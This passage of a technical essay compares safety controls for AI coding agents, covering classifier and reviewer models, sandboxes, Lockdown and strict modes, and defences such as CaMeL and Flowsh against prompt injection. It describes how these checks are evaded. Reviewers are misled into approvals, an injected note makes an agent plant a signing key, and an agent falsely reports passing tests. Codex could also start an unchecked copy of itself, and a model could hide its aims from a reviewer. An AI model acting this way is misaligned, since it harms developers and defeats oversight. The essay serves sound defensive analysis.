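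The classifier has soft-deny and hard-deny rules. A soft-deny rule blocks an action unless an exception applies or the user has specifically asked for that action. "Clean up the repo" isn't specific enough to allow a force push, but "force-push this branch" is. A hard-deny rule has no exceptions and applies even when the user specifically asks for the action. The built-in hard-deny rule covers data exfiltration. A user who wants to send data that this rule blocks has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

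This hard-deny rule applies regardless of what the user asked for, so it could help in cases like Anthropic's phishing exercise, where the user's own request included the theft. But the rule is still probabilistic despite its name, because it depends on the classifier correctly identifying an action as exfiltration.

A deny rule in the permission settings is firmer because ordinary software applies it before the classifier runs, in every mode. A company can also delete the built-in exfiltration rule by accident if it writes its own hard-deny list for the classifier and leaves out the marker that includes the defaults. It would be safer to make people remove that rule explicitly.

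Users can also set limits in conversation, for instance by telling Claude not to push any code. The classifier then blocks pushes until the user lifts the limit. However, Claude Code doesn't store the limit as a rule. In a long session, it may shorten the conversation and drop the message that contained the limit.

### Screening incoming text and repeated blocks

Auto mode also uses a separate probe to scan the results of tool calls, such as web pages and files, for text that looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. If the probe finds any, it adds a warning before Claude reads the result. The suspicious text stays in place, so Claude can still follow it. To succeed, an attack has to mislead Claude into taking an action that the classifier, which doesn't see the injected text, also approves.

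If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. This gives the user a chance to notice an agent that keeps trying to reach a forbidden goal, though the blocks may only mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. Approving the next action turns auto mode back on. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude keeps working.

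Agents can delegate work to other agents, called subagents. A subagent treats the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so a harmful task could look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, the subagent's actions as it works, and its final report. If the classifier flags the report, the main agent still receives it, but with a warning attached.

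### How Auto-review works in Codex

OpenAI's Auto-review makes a smaller change, which OpenAI describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" (*Auto-review*). Codex keeps the same sandbox and approval policy, but a reviewer model answers the requests that would otherwise go to the user.

When the agent runs a command that needs the network, the sandbox blocks the connection and Codex requests permission to connect. The reviewer approves or denies the request and gives a reason. It also reviews edits outside the workspace, visits to new websites and calls to MCP tools that need approval. It does not review commands that can run inside the sandbox, and it reviews nothing under the `never` policy because Codex makes no requests.

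After the reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same result in another way. The agent must find a safer approach or ask the user. Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

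The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far, such as by weakening security settings. Testers at OpenAI also found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such reviewers ever to provide firm guarantees, and they warn that a model deliberately hiding its aims could make a harmful request look ordinary or do its damage inside the sandbox.

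### The difference between auto mode and Auto-review

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Optional, and off at first | Required for the feature to have any role |
| Actions reviewed | Most commands and other actions with possible side effects | Requests to go beyond the sandbox and other actions that need approval |
| What the reviewer receives | The user's messages, project instructions and tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's updates, tool calls and relevant tool results |
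| After repeated refusals | Returns to manual prompts | Stops the agent's turn |

The most important difference between Codex and Claude Code is the sandbox. Codex runs each action inside a sandbox unless a person or the reviewer model approves an exception. In Claude Code with the sandbox off, any shell command that the classifier approves runs with the developer's full access. A wrong approval can cause serious harm in either product, but the Codex reviewer has far fewer chances to make one. In the OpenAI example, 93% of actions did not need its review.

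Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the Codex reviewer can see tool results. It can also look up missing details, though it rarely does. This access may help it interpret unusual requests better, but may also expose it to text written by an attacker. When Anthropic tried also giving its classifier tool results and Claude's own messages, the classifier did worse on a set of overreaching actions. The test didn't involve Codex's reviewer, so it doesn't show which product made the safer choice.

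### The study with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what was presented to them as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

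The testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the totals and the number of commands that only one side caught, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

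Asking these testers to check auto mode's approvals would have helped very little. They caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which would have raised the combined rate from 89% to 89.6%. The other 110 commands, about one in ten of the total, got past both.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the dangerous command's position in the session, which would help separate the two explanations.

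Anthropic ran this study on its own product while preparing to make it the default. The setting was also artificial, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose, and a developer whose company's database was at risk might check more carefully. But developers who use an agent every day see far more prompts than the testers did. The gap is probably too large for these limitations to explain, because even people who caught four times as many of the commands as the testers did would have caught only about 54% of them.

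The commands in the study were clearly dangerous, so the results show little about actions that are harmful only in context, such as sending code to a repository that turns out to be public. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the study, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent's actions caused and how clearly the user had asked for those actions. A harm score of seven out of ten meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

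Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other level of harm that Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment, this comparison uses real work, but it's weaker evidence about what caused the difference. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless auto mode sessions more readily, auto mode would look safer than it was. A model did the grading and may have misjudged what the user wanted.

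Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode wasn't yet the default. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so people may have used it more often around production systems, where a mistake does more damage. That could explain some of the gap even if both kinds of approval worked equally well. A trial that randomly assigned similar users to each mode would settle much of this, and Anthropic has enough users to run one.

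### Reviewer models, tired people and sandboxes

A reviewer model only has to do better than people do in practice, and many people click through approval prompts or turn them off. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that, for risks such as prompt injection and data exfiltration, the danger with auto mode is "far lower than the average human reviewer". The evidence supports this for obvious dangers and inattentive reviewers, but it doesn't show that auto mode is better than a careful expert. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

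Reviewer models can also distinguish between actions that a sandbox treats the same. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. A sandbox that allowed connections to the cloud provider would have allowed both roles. Auto mode's classifier also now checks whether a code repository is public or private before Claude sends code there, whereas a domain allowlist would either allow both or block both.

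A reviewer model decides before a command runs and may not have enough information to predict what the command will do. Suppose an agent working on an unfamiliar project asks to run the project's tests. The classifier can consider a script that the agent wrote earlier, because the script appears in the tool calls. It presumably has much less information about a script that came with the project, since it doesn't receive the contents of files the agent has read. If that script tries to copy private files elsewhere, a sandbox can still stop it after the classifier has approved the command.

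Reviewers can also be too permissive without causing an obvious failure. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences, including auto mode, by asking whether they would allow actions that a task didn't require. In one task, the user wants an agent to update a rent payment, and a good defence should allow that but refuse to redirect another payment to a stranger. Ordinary tests reveal excessive permissions only if the agent happens to attempt the harmful action. The five defences varied widely in how much unnecessary access they allowed. Results also changed when the same questions were repeated, so a model that correctly refuses an action once may allow it the next time.

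Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't require a sandbox, but that adding one gives another layer of protection. That advice seems too relaxed for an agent that reads text from strangers and has access to valuable data. About one in ten of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment got past auto mode, and without a sandbox nothing else would have contained them. OpenAI's rules for its own staff, which require a sandbox and use the reviewer only for exceptions, are a better model. Claude Code users can get close to this by turning on its sandbox alongside auto mode.

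People still have a useful role if the software asks them less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that asks a person about five actions and another that asks about hundreds. In the second system, the person is approving by habit by the three-hundredth request and lets a malicious action through, so the system with more human oversight is less safe. The best number of requests is therefore well below one per action.

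In Claude Code, a developer can keep auto mode on and add an ask rule for a few serious actions, such as pushing code. The rule makes Claude Code ask for approval regardless of the classifier's decision. It matches only the beginning of a command, so the same action written differently may not trigger it. For a more reliable checkpoint, Anthropic recommends a hook that inspects the whole command.

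## Modes that put many restrictions behind one switch

A developer who wants to keep Claude Code from sending private data anywhere has to configure several settings, and a mistake in any one of them may be enough for an attacker. The developer has to turn on the sandbox, make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, turn off retries outside the sandbox, and keep the list of allowed sites strict. The built-in web tools, MCP servers and hooks need their own rules because the sandbox doesn't cover them.

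Few people are likely to get all of this right, so some vendors offer a mode that applies several restrictions at once. The vendor knows which features can reach the network, and if it finds a new gap, it can add a restriction for everyone who uses the mode.

Google's Antigravity coding tool has a mode that turns on many restrictions with one switch. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does something similar for ChatGPT, but it does not change network access in Codex.

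### Strict mode in Antigravity

Google now calls Antigravity's highest security setting strict mode. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* refers to Secure Mode, which appears to be an older name for the same setting.

Strict mode turns on Antigravity's sandbox for commands and denies it network access, according to Google documentation that a user quoted in the forum thread *Error executing cascade step*. CyberScoop adds that the agent can't write code outside its working directory. In the planted-issue example, a command that tried to send the credentials file to an outside address would fail.

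The mode also asks for confirmation before the agent opens certain folders. Version 2.1.1, released in June 2026, added `.vscode` and `.cache` to the list, according to a reply to Erick_Joseph in *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* Adding `.vscode` is useful because that folder can hold tasks that start programs. People already in strict mode got the change just by updating.

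Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* puts the choice of security mode under Advanced Settings. The options are Full access, Sandboxed and Strict, and a new installation starts in Full access, according to a user in the forum thread *Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode*. The developers who would benefit most from a single switch are probably the least likely to look in Advanced Settings for it.

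Antigravity's command-line version has an option called `strict` too, but Google describes it differently. In Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, it is one of four settings for tool permissions:

| Setting | What happens when the agent wants to act |
|---|---|
| `request-review` (default) | Antigravity asks the user, unless the user has approved the action in advance |
| `proceed-in-sandbox` | Commands run in a sandbox without asking |
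| `always-proceed` | Commands run directly on the computer without asking |
| `strict` | Tools that only read can run; Antigravity asks about everything else |

The sandbox has its own switch on the same settings screen and is off by default. Anyone who chooses `strict` on the command line should check that the sandbox is also on. Without the sandbox, `strict` relies on the user to read each prompt carefully, which many people don't do.

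### A tool that the mode's checks missed

In January 2026, Pillar Security reported a flaw in a built-in Antigravity tool that the mode's checks did not cover, and Google fixed it in February. Such gaps are common in shell sandboxes. They matter more in a vendor's strictest mode, because people choose that mode when they have something to protect and may then stop looking for other defences.

A safer design would keep each tool off in the strict mode until someone had established what the tool can do and which limit applies to it. If the vendor forgot to classify a new tool, it would stay off rather than run without a limit. The vendor would also have to repeat the check whenever a tool changed, since a mode that covers everything at launch can miss a feature added later.

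The `strict` option on Antigravity's command line also depends on correct classification. It lets tools classified as read-only run without approval, so it is safe only if none of them does anything but read.

### When one restriction fails

Bundling can also cause people to lose several protections when only one of them has a problem. After an update, some Windows users found that Antigravity could no longer run any commands and showed an error that Windows didn't support sandboxing. One of them found that strict mode was turning the sandbox on, and switched strict mode off so that commands would run again. Others in the thread did the same, though it didn't work for everyone. One person resorted to running commands by hand in a terminal and reporting the results to the agent.

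Antigravity was right to block commands without the sandbox, but users had to turn off the whole mode to work around the missing sandbox. A better design would have kept the other limits and asked users to approve each command until the sandbox worked.

Sandboxing later became an option on Windows. In June 2026, a Windows user reported that in Sandboxed mode the agent got stuck even on a command to write one word to a file, while Full access worked. Someone else tried to reproduce the fault and couldn't. We can't tell from a few forum posts how common such faults are, but they may lead a person who prefers the safer mode to use the least safe one.

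### What Lockdown Mode turns off in ChatGPT

Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex. If a developer has given Codex open internet access and then turns on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT, Codex can still contact any site. The developer has to restrict Codex through its own sandbox and network settings.

The mode is still a useful comparison, because OpenAI designed it to block the last step of a theft, when data leaves for the attacker. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the features it changes. The last column below gives the likely reason for each:

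| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | How the feature could leak data |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only | A request to a live site can carry data in its address |
| Images | ChatGPT can't fetch images from the web and may not show any in ordinary replies | Loading an image sends a request to the server that hosts it |
| Deep research, which writes reports from many sources | Off | It makes many web requests with little supervision |
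| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT acts on websites | Off | It can type data into a site as well as read from it |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window | The user can't approve network access | The code could contact any address |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse | A download is also a request to an outside server |

Users can still upload files and generate images. The mode doesn't change conversation sharing or memory, which lets ChatGPT recall details from earlier chats. It also doesn't affect whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models. Someone who expects "lockdown" to mean general privacy could easily miss this.

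OpenAI says it turned some features off entirely because it couldn't provide strong deterministic guarantees for them, which explains why the mode removes so much. Antigravity would have benefited from a similar design, one that keeps a feature off until the vendor can show that a limit covers it.

The February release covered ChatGPT's plans for enterprises, universities, healthcare and teachers. OpenAI said the mode was meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people didn't need it. On 4 June it began extending the mode to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. By then it was also recommending the mode for times when someone would give up features for stricter limits, which could apply to almost anybody with a sensitive document.

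### Connected apps in Lockdown Mode

In Lockdown Mode, the limits on ChatGPT's connections to outside apps, such as a company's document store or code host, depend on the type of account. On personal and self-managed business accounts, the mode blocks actions that change something in an app and live access to outside services, where these conflict with its protections. ChatGPT's personal finance and shopping-agent features don't work at all.

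In workspaces that an organisation manages, the mode doesn't automatically turn off every app, because some work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow, so the strength of the mode depends heavily on their choices. OpenAI advises them roughly as follows:

- Don't enable untrusted apps, even for reading.
- Don't enable actions that write to a trusted app if an outsider might see the result.
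- Be cautious with writing that only trusted people can see, and with reading from trusted apps.

Reading from a trusted app is unlikely to send data out, but it can bring private data into the conversation. If another app can publish text, an injected instruction could then cause ChatGPT to publish that data. An administrator who reviews each app separately might approve both without noticing this risk. For a code host, it would be safer to let ChatGPT read the company's projects but not post comments on public ones.

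OpenAI doesn't promise that the mode prevents all data theft. It warns that enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques still pose risks, and that injected instructions can still reach the model. By November 2026, OpenAI had patched one way to bypass the mode.

### Elevated Risk labels

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode together with Elevated Risk labels, which do appear in Codex. The label marks features whose risks the industry hasn't yet fully addressed, most often prompt injection. Developers see it on the Codex screen for granting internet access, along with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. The label also appears in ChatGPT and in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser.

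According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, the company offers labelled features as optional early access, not covered by the standard warranties for its generally available services. A business that turns on internet access for Codex may therefore take on legal as well as technical risk.

The warning label doesn't restrict anything, but it appears when a developer is about to enable a feature that could let data out, which is better than a general caution in the documentation. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough, after which users will have to rely on OpenAI's judgement of its own safeguards.

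### Strict mode and Lockdown Mode compared

| | Antigravity's strict mode | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The coding agent's commands, file changes and network access | ChatGPT features that connect to the web or outside services, but not network access in Codex |
| Default state | Off | Off |
| Who can switch it off | The user | On personal and self-managed business accounts, the user; in managed workspaces, an owner who removes the person from the Lockdown Mode role |
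| What stays enabled | Reading, work inside the project, and other actions that the user approves | Cached browsing, uploads, memory, image generation, and any apps the administrator allows |

Strict mode limits changes to the developer's computer as well as outgoing data. Lockdown Mode mainly limits outgoing data, so a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer.

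They also differ in how easily a user can make an exception. ChatGPT users who control their own setting can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, but that chat may still draw on ChatGPT's memory, including private details from protected chats. According to Google's guide, Antigravity 2.0 lets a developer change security settings for each project. A developer can therefore keep the strictest settings for valuable code and relax them for a hobby project, but someone who tightens the general settings may forget that one project has looser ones.

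### How organisations keep people in a mode

An employee with a deadline may turn off a restriction that the company considers essential. ChatGPT's managed workspaces address this by having an administrator assign people to a Lockdown Mode role. Its restrictions apply even if another of their roles allows the blocked feature.

Claude Code has managed settings for the same purpose. An administrator can put them in a protected system folder, install them with device-management software or deliver them from Anthropic's servers. They override the developer's own settings, the project's settings and any options typed at startup. They can turn on the sandbox, make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, stop it from retrying commands outside the sandbox and disable `bypassPermissions` mode. A company can combine these settings into its own strict mode that developers can't turn off.

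Claude Code normally combines list entries from the different levels, so if an administrator approves three websites, a developer can still add a fourth. To prevent this, the administrator also has to turn on the option that accepts only managed entries.

In Codex, administrators can write a requirements file that lists the sandbox modes and approval policies people may choose. If the list contains only `read-only` and `workspace-write`, nobody can select `danger-full-access`. When a developer's own configuration specifies a forbidden mode, Codex falls back to a permitted one and notifies the developer. OpenAI uses similar requirements to keep its own staff from using full access. Such requirements should also block the workaround that Trębacz and colleagues found, in which a rule let Codex start a second copy of itself with its checks off, because the second copy would be subject to the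 same requirements. Administrators still need a separate rule for MCP servers.

Google offers administrators separate policies for Antigravity, and Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* lists their defaults. The defaults deny access to files outside the working folders and turn off MCP servers and browser access, but they also turn off the sandbox and always let commands run without asking. The same document advises administrators to require review or a sandbox for commands, so the defaults give less protection than Google recommends.

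Some of these policies are also narrower than they look. The list of allowed web addresses applies only to Antigravity's browser agent, so an administrator can't use it to restrict which addresses shell commands contact. In Android Studio and JetBrains editors, the controls on MCP servers work only on a "best-effort basis", because those editors can add MCP tools that the policy doesn't govern.

Managed settings apply only to the product they belong to. A developer who finds the company's Claude Code settings too restrictive might install another agent with no restrictions. A developer with administrator rights on the computer may also be able to edit the settings file. A company with valuable code therefore still needs limits outside the agent, such as narrow credentials and a network firewall.

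### Lost features and misleading names

Lockdown Mode is a reasonable trade-off for an executive who mainly asks ChatGPT about uploaded documents. The executive loses current search results and a few features, but can still ask about the documents. Strict mode disrupts a developer's work more, because coding agents often need the network.

Developers can avoid some of this inconvenience by installing packages first and turning on strict mode before the agent reads bug reports or other text from strangers, much as Codex cloud does with its setup script. This fails when the agent needs something else halfway through. People would be less likely to go back to full access if the mode allowed one temporary exception, such as access to a single package server.

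The settings screen also has to show the correct mode. In the forum thread *Antigravity 2.0.3*, several users reported that the security setting went back to Full Access each time they reopened the screen. One checked the saved settings and concluded that only the display was wrong. Another replied that they wouldn't trust the app while the fault remained. This is understandable, since a user who can't rely on the display has no easy way to know what the agent is allowed to do. It would be more dangerous if the screen showed "Strict" while the agent had full access, because the user would have no reason to check.

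Even when the display works, a mode's name can mislead if it suggests too much protection. "Strict" and "Lockdown" indicate how cautious a mode is meant to be, but not what it covers. A developer who turns on Lockdown Mode could reasonably assume that it applies to all OpenAI products, including Codex. Cursor more modestly calls its run modes "best-effort guardrails" and not a hard security boundary, though few people will read that before choosing one. Names such as Codex's `read-only` and `workspace-write` are more informative because they describe what the agent can do, but even `workspace-write` doesn't indicate that commands can read almost the whole computer.

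## Whether restrictions address prompt injection itself

Most restricted modes don't stop prompt injection. A sandbox or an allowlist applies the same limits whether or not the model is following a planted instruction, so it still works when the model has been tricked. But a developer can turn on every limit and still have an agent that is following an attacker's instructions.

### Obeying, steering and damage

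A defence can try to keep the model from obeying injected text. It can also assume that a model will sometimes obey, and try to keep the text from steering what the agent does. Or it can assume that some harmful actions will go ahead, and limit the damage. The restrictions described so far divide up like this:

| Aim | Restrictions and checks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model from obeying | Training against injection; auto mode's probe, which adds warnings to suspicious tool results | The model misjudges the text |
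| Keep injected text from steering actions | Approval by a person; auto mode's classifier; Codex's Auto-review | The reviewer approves a harmful action |
| Limit the damage | Sandboxes and virtual machines; rules against reading files; hidden credentials; allowlists; cached search; CapScope's permissions; Antigravity's strict mode; Lockdown Mode | An action that the limits permit does harm |

Trust prompts for unfamiliar projects are hard to classify in the table because they mostly protect against ordinary malicious code, such as a settings file that can start a program without any model reading it. However, VS Code's Restricted Mode also keeps planted text away from the model until the user grants trust.

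Nearly everything that vendors market as a mode is in the bottom row. OpenAI acknowledges this, describing Lockdown Mode as a way to help prevent "the final stage of data exfiltration", which means injections can still affect ChatGPT's answers. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) take the same position in *LACUNA*, which describes a system that checks an agent's code against its permissions before running it. They consider untrusted text certain to influence a model that reads it, and write, "We only bound what that influence can do."

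### What an injected agent can do inside a tight boundary

A coding agent has to edit code, so an attacker can use it to write bad code. Bouras and colleagues describe a developer who asks an agent to fix failing login tests. The test output includes a planted note, disguised as a routine build message, that leads the agent to put a signing key the attacker knows into the source code. If someone later merges the change, the attacker can forge logins. Neither a sandbox nor an allowlist would block the edit, because the agent has only changed an ordinary source file in the workspace.

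Their experiments used less harmful planted actions of the same kind, in small Python projects. A rule that blocked familiar dangers, such as reading secrets or deleting folders, made almost no difference. The planted action ran in 46 of 75 runs with the rule and 47 without it. With CapScope it ran in three, mainly because the agent that ran the tests had no permission to edit source files. The model still attempted the planted action in 34 of those 75 runs. CapScope limited what the agent could do without making the model any harder to fool.

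An injected agent can also mislead the developer by saying that the tests passed when they didn't, or by describing a weakened security check as a cleanup. It needs no special permission to do this, and a developer who reads the agent's summary before the code is more likely to miss the problem.

A compromised agent can also misuse a permitted service, as in the Cowork case, where files left through Anthropic's own API. Some injections outlast the session. Anthropic points out that agents now keep more context between sessions, in memory features, `CLAUDE.md` files and project folders. An injection in any of these returns each time the agent starts, possibly after the developer has relaxed the limits for an unrelated task.

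Careful review of the finished change is still the main protection against bad code, and no restricted mode replaces it.

### The phishing exercise

Many defences check whether the agent's actions match what the user wants. In this case they did, because the user had supplied the instruction. Training a model to distrust web pages and tool results wouldn't have helped, since the instruction came from neither, and a scanner for incoming content would have found nothing suspicious. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Auto mode's rule against exfiltration might still have stopped the theft, but only if the classifier recognised it.

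File and network limits would still apply after a prompt injection because they don't depend on who gave the instruction. The agent couldn't read a credentials folder that it's blocked from opening, or upload data to an outside address that isn't on the allowlist.

By default, though, Claude Code's sandbox would normally have asked the user whether to allow the new site, and the user, who had just believed the email, might have agreed. A strict allowlist is safer here because it blocks unlisted sites without asking.

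Anthropic staff later shared the prompt on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. This meant that a prompt written to fool a person could reach agents directly. Anthropic added a distinctive piece of text to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

### Training the model and screening what it reads

The most direct remedy is a model that doesn't follow injected instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) distinguishes defences that change the model from defences that change what it reads. Developers can train a model to give text from tools less authority than the user's request, or use a second model to remove suspected instructions from incoming text. Simpler methods mark the untrusted passages or repeat the user's task after them.

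These methods are easy to add to an existing agent, and they are the only ones that address injection at its source. But they depend on behaviour a model has learned, so they can't guarantee protection.

Defences that make a model ignore instructions in the text it reads are harder to apply to coding agents than to most others. A project's README contains build instructions, and a bug report describes what to fix. An agent that ignored every such instruction would be safe from indirect injection but nearly useless. The model therefore has to judge which instructions from strangers to follow.

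Good results on one test may therefore not carry over to less predictable work. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo, a widely used test of agents under attack, and on a new set of tasks that require the agent to adapt more as it works. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on the new set. GPT-4o without any defence completed around half on both. Most of the defences added to GPT-4o let very few attacks succeed on the new tasks, but largely because they were so restrictive that they also blocked legitimate work.

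### Separating the planner from the reader

Agents usually put everything into one prompt. Pirch and colleagues found this in all four general-purpose agents they examined and compared it to an operating system that fails to keep programs apart.

Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and decides which tools to use, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's output by name without seeing it. For instance, it can ask the software to display "summary 1".

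This stops planted text from adding actions, but planted text can still corrupt the data those actions use. If the quarantined model has to find someone's email address in a set of notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can make it return a different address. The privileged model then follows its original plan but sends a private document to the attacker.

Researchers at Google DeepMind addressed this flaw in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, it works as follows:

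1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model to extract it.
4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the tags.
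5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

Willison (2025) adds in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the software can ask the user when a policy doesn't give an answer. He called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI.

### The planted issue in CaMeL

Suppose the developer asks for a fix to the bug in issue 412 and a comment explaining it. A simplified plan, with invented function names, might be:

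```python
issue = read_issue(412)
bug = ask_reader("Which file is faulty, and how?", issue)
code = read_file(bug.file)
fix = ask_reader("Correct this code.", code, bug.problem)
write_file(bug.file, fix)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise the fix.", fix)
post_comment(412, summary)
```

Only the quarantined reader receives the planted instruction to send the credentials file to an outside address. The reader has no tools, and no step in the plan contacts that address, so the instruction fails however persuasive it is.

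But the planted text could still corrupt a value, for example by making the reader name the credentials file as the faulty one. The tags on `bug.file` show that its value came from a public issue, so a policy can block opening the file unless it is in the source folder. Without that policy, the interpreter opens the credentials file and tags its contents as readable only by the developer. The fix and the summary inherit that tag. A policy on comments can then block the last line, because anyone can read a comment on a public issue.

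If the project's code is private, the same policy also blocks a comment containing an honest summary unless the developer approves it.

The line that writes the fix has a worse problem, because the fix depends on the issue and is therefore untrusted as well. A policy that refuses all untrusted edits stops the agent from fixing the bug, and one that allows them gives the attacker some influence over the code. CaMeL can track where a fix came from but can't check whether the fix is good.

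The plan is also much too simple. In practice, an agent runs the tests, reads an error and opens another file because of it. The privileged model doesn't receive the error, so its plan has to cover possible outcomes in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner wrote branches for many possible situations, and the average plan grew to about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add a new action, but could sometimes push the agent onto the wrong branch.

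### How secure CaMeL is and how much work it completes

Two independent groups have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, used its banking tasks and two models, with the policy checks on and off. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on the full benchmark. The banking rows below combine both models and count only the attack runs that finished:

| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
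|---|---|---|
| Banking, policy checks off | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 (69%) |
| Banking, policy checks on | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 (38%) |
| Full benchmark, in *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |

Separating the planner from the reader provides most of the security. In about two-thirds of the banking combinations, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never include. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. Developers would probably turn the checks off if their agents finished only a third of their work.

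Tracking data cannot stop some attacks. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. If an attacker has changed the file, the malicious payment is what the user asked for. A developer who tells an agent to "do whatever the issue says" creates the same problem.

Garby and colleagues also found places where CaMeL lost track of a value's origin. They built a similar agent, Randori, in a small programming language whose tracking they proved correct. Its planner can explicitly accept a piece of untrusted data where the task requires it. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both in the task that takes payment instructions from a file.

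CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically hold when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues restored it by sending untrusted data separately from the instructions.

These designs limit what an agent can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, highlights a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. That limit is reasonable for an assistant that only books meetings, but it takes much more away from a coding agent, which users value because it can try almost anything.

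### Tracking data through shell commands

CaMeL works best with tools whose effects are clear in advance, such as one that sends an email, but a shell command can start a script that does almost anything. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), which came mainly from Microsoft researchers, therefore runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it reads and which sites it contacts. It keeps the command's file changes separate until they pass a policy check, and it checks each network request before sending it.

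In the planted-issue example, the agent could read the issue and then download a public package, because it would have no private data to leak. If it opened the credentials file after reading the issue, Flowsh would block any later request to a site not allowed to receive those credentials. An ordinary allowlist can't make this distinction because it treats every request to a site alike.

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh under the harsh assumption that once planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model produced. Blocked attacks therefore couldn't be credited to the model's own resistance. With nobody available to approve exceptions, Flowsh blocked all 40 attacks in a set of office and software tasks. It also completed 61.8% of runs on Terminal-Bench, a separate set of command-line tasks. A sandbox based on Claude Code's settings completed 64.8% but let through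 three of 39 attacks. A very strict sandbox stopped every attack but completed only 2.2%.

Flowsh takes between 0.4 and 1 second for each shell call, compared with less than 0.1 for a plain sandbox. Most developers would hardly notice this next to the time the model takes. However, someone has to label files and sites correctly. Flowsh also allows untrusted edits in the task's own folder, so it has the same problem with bad code as CaMeL.

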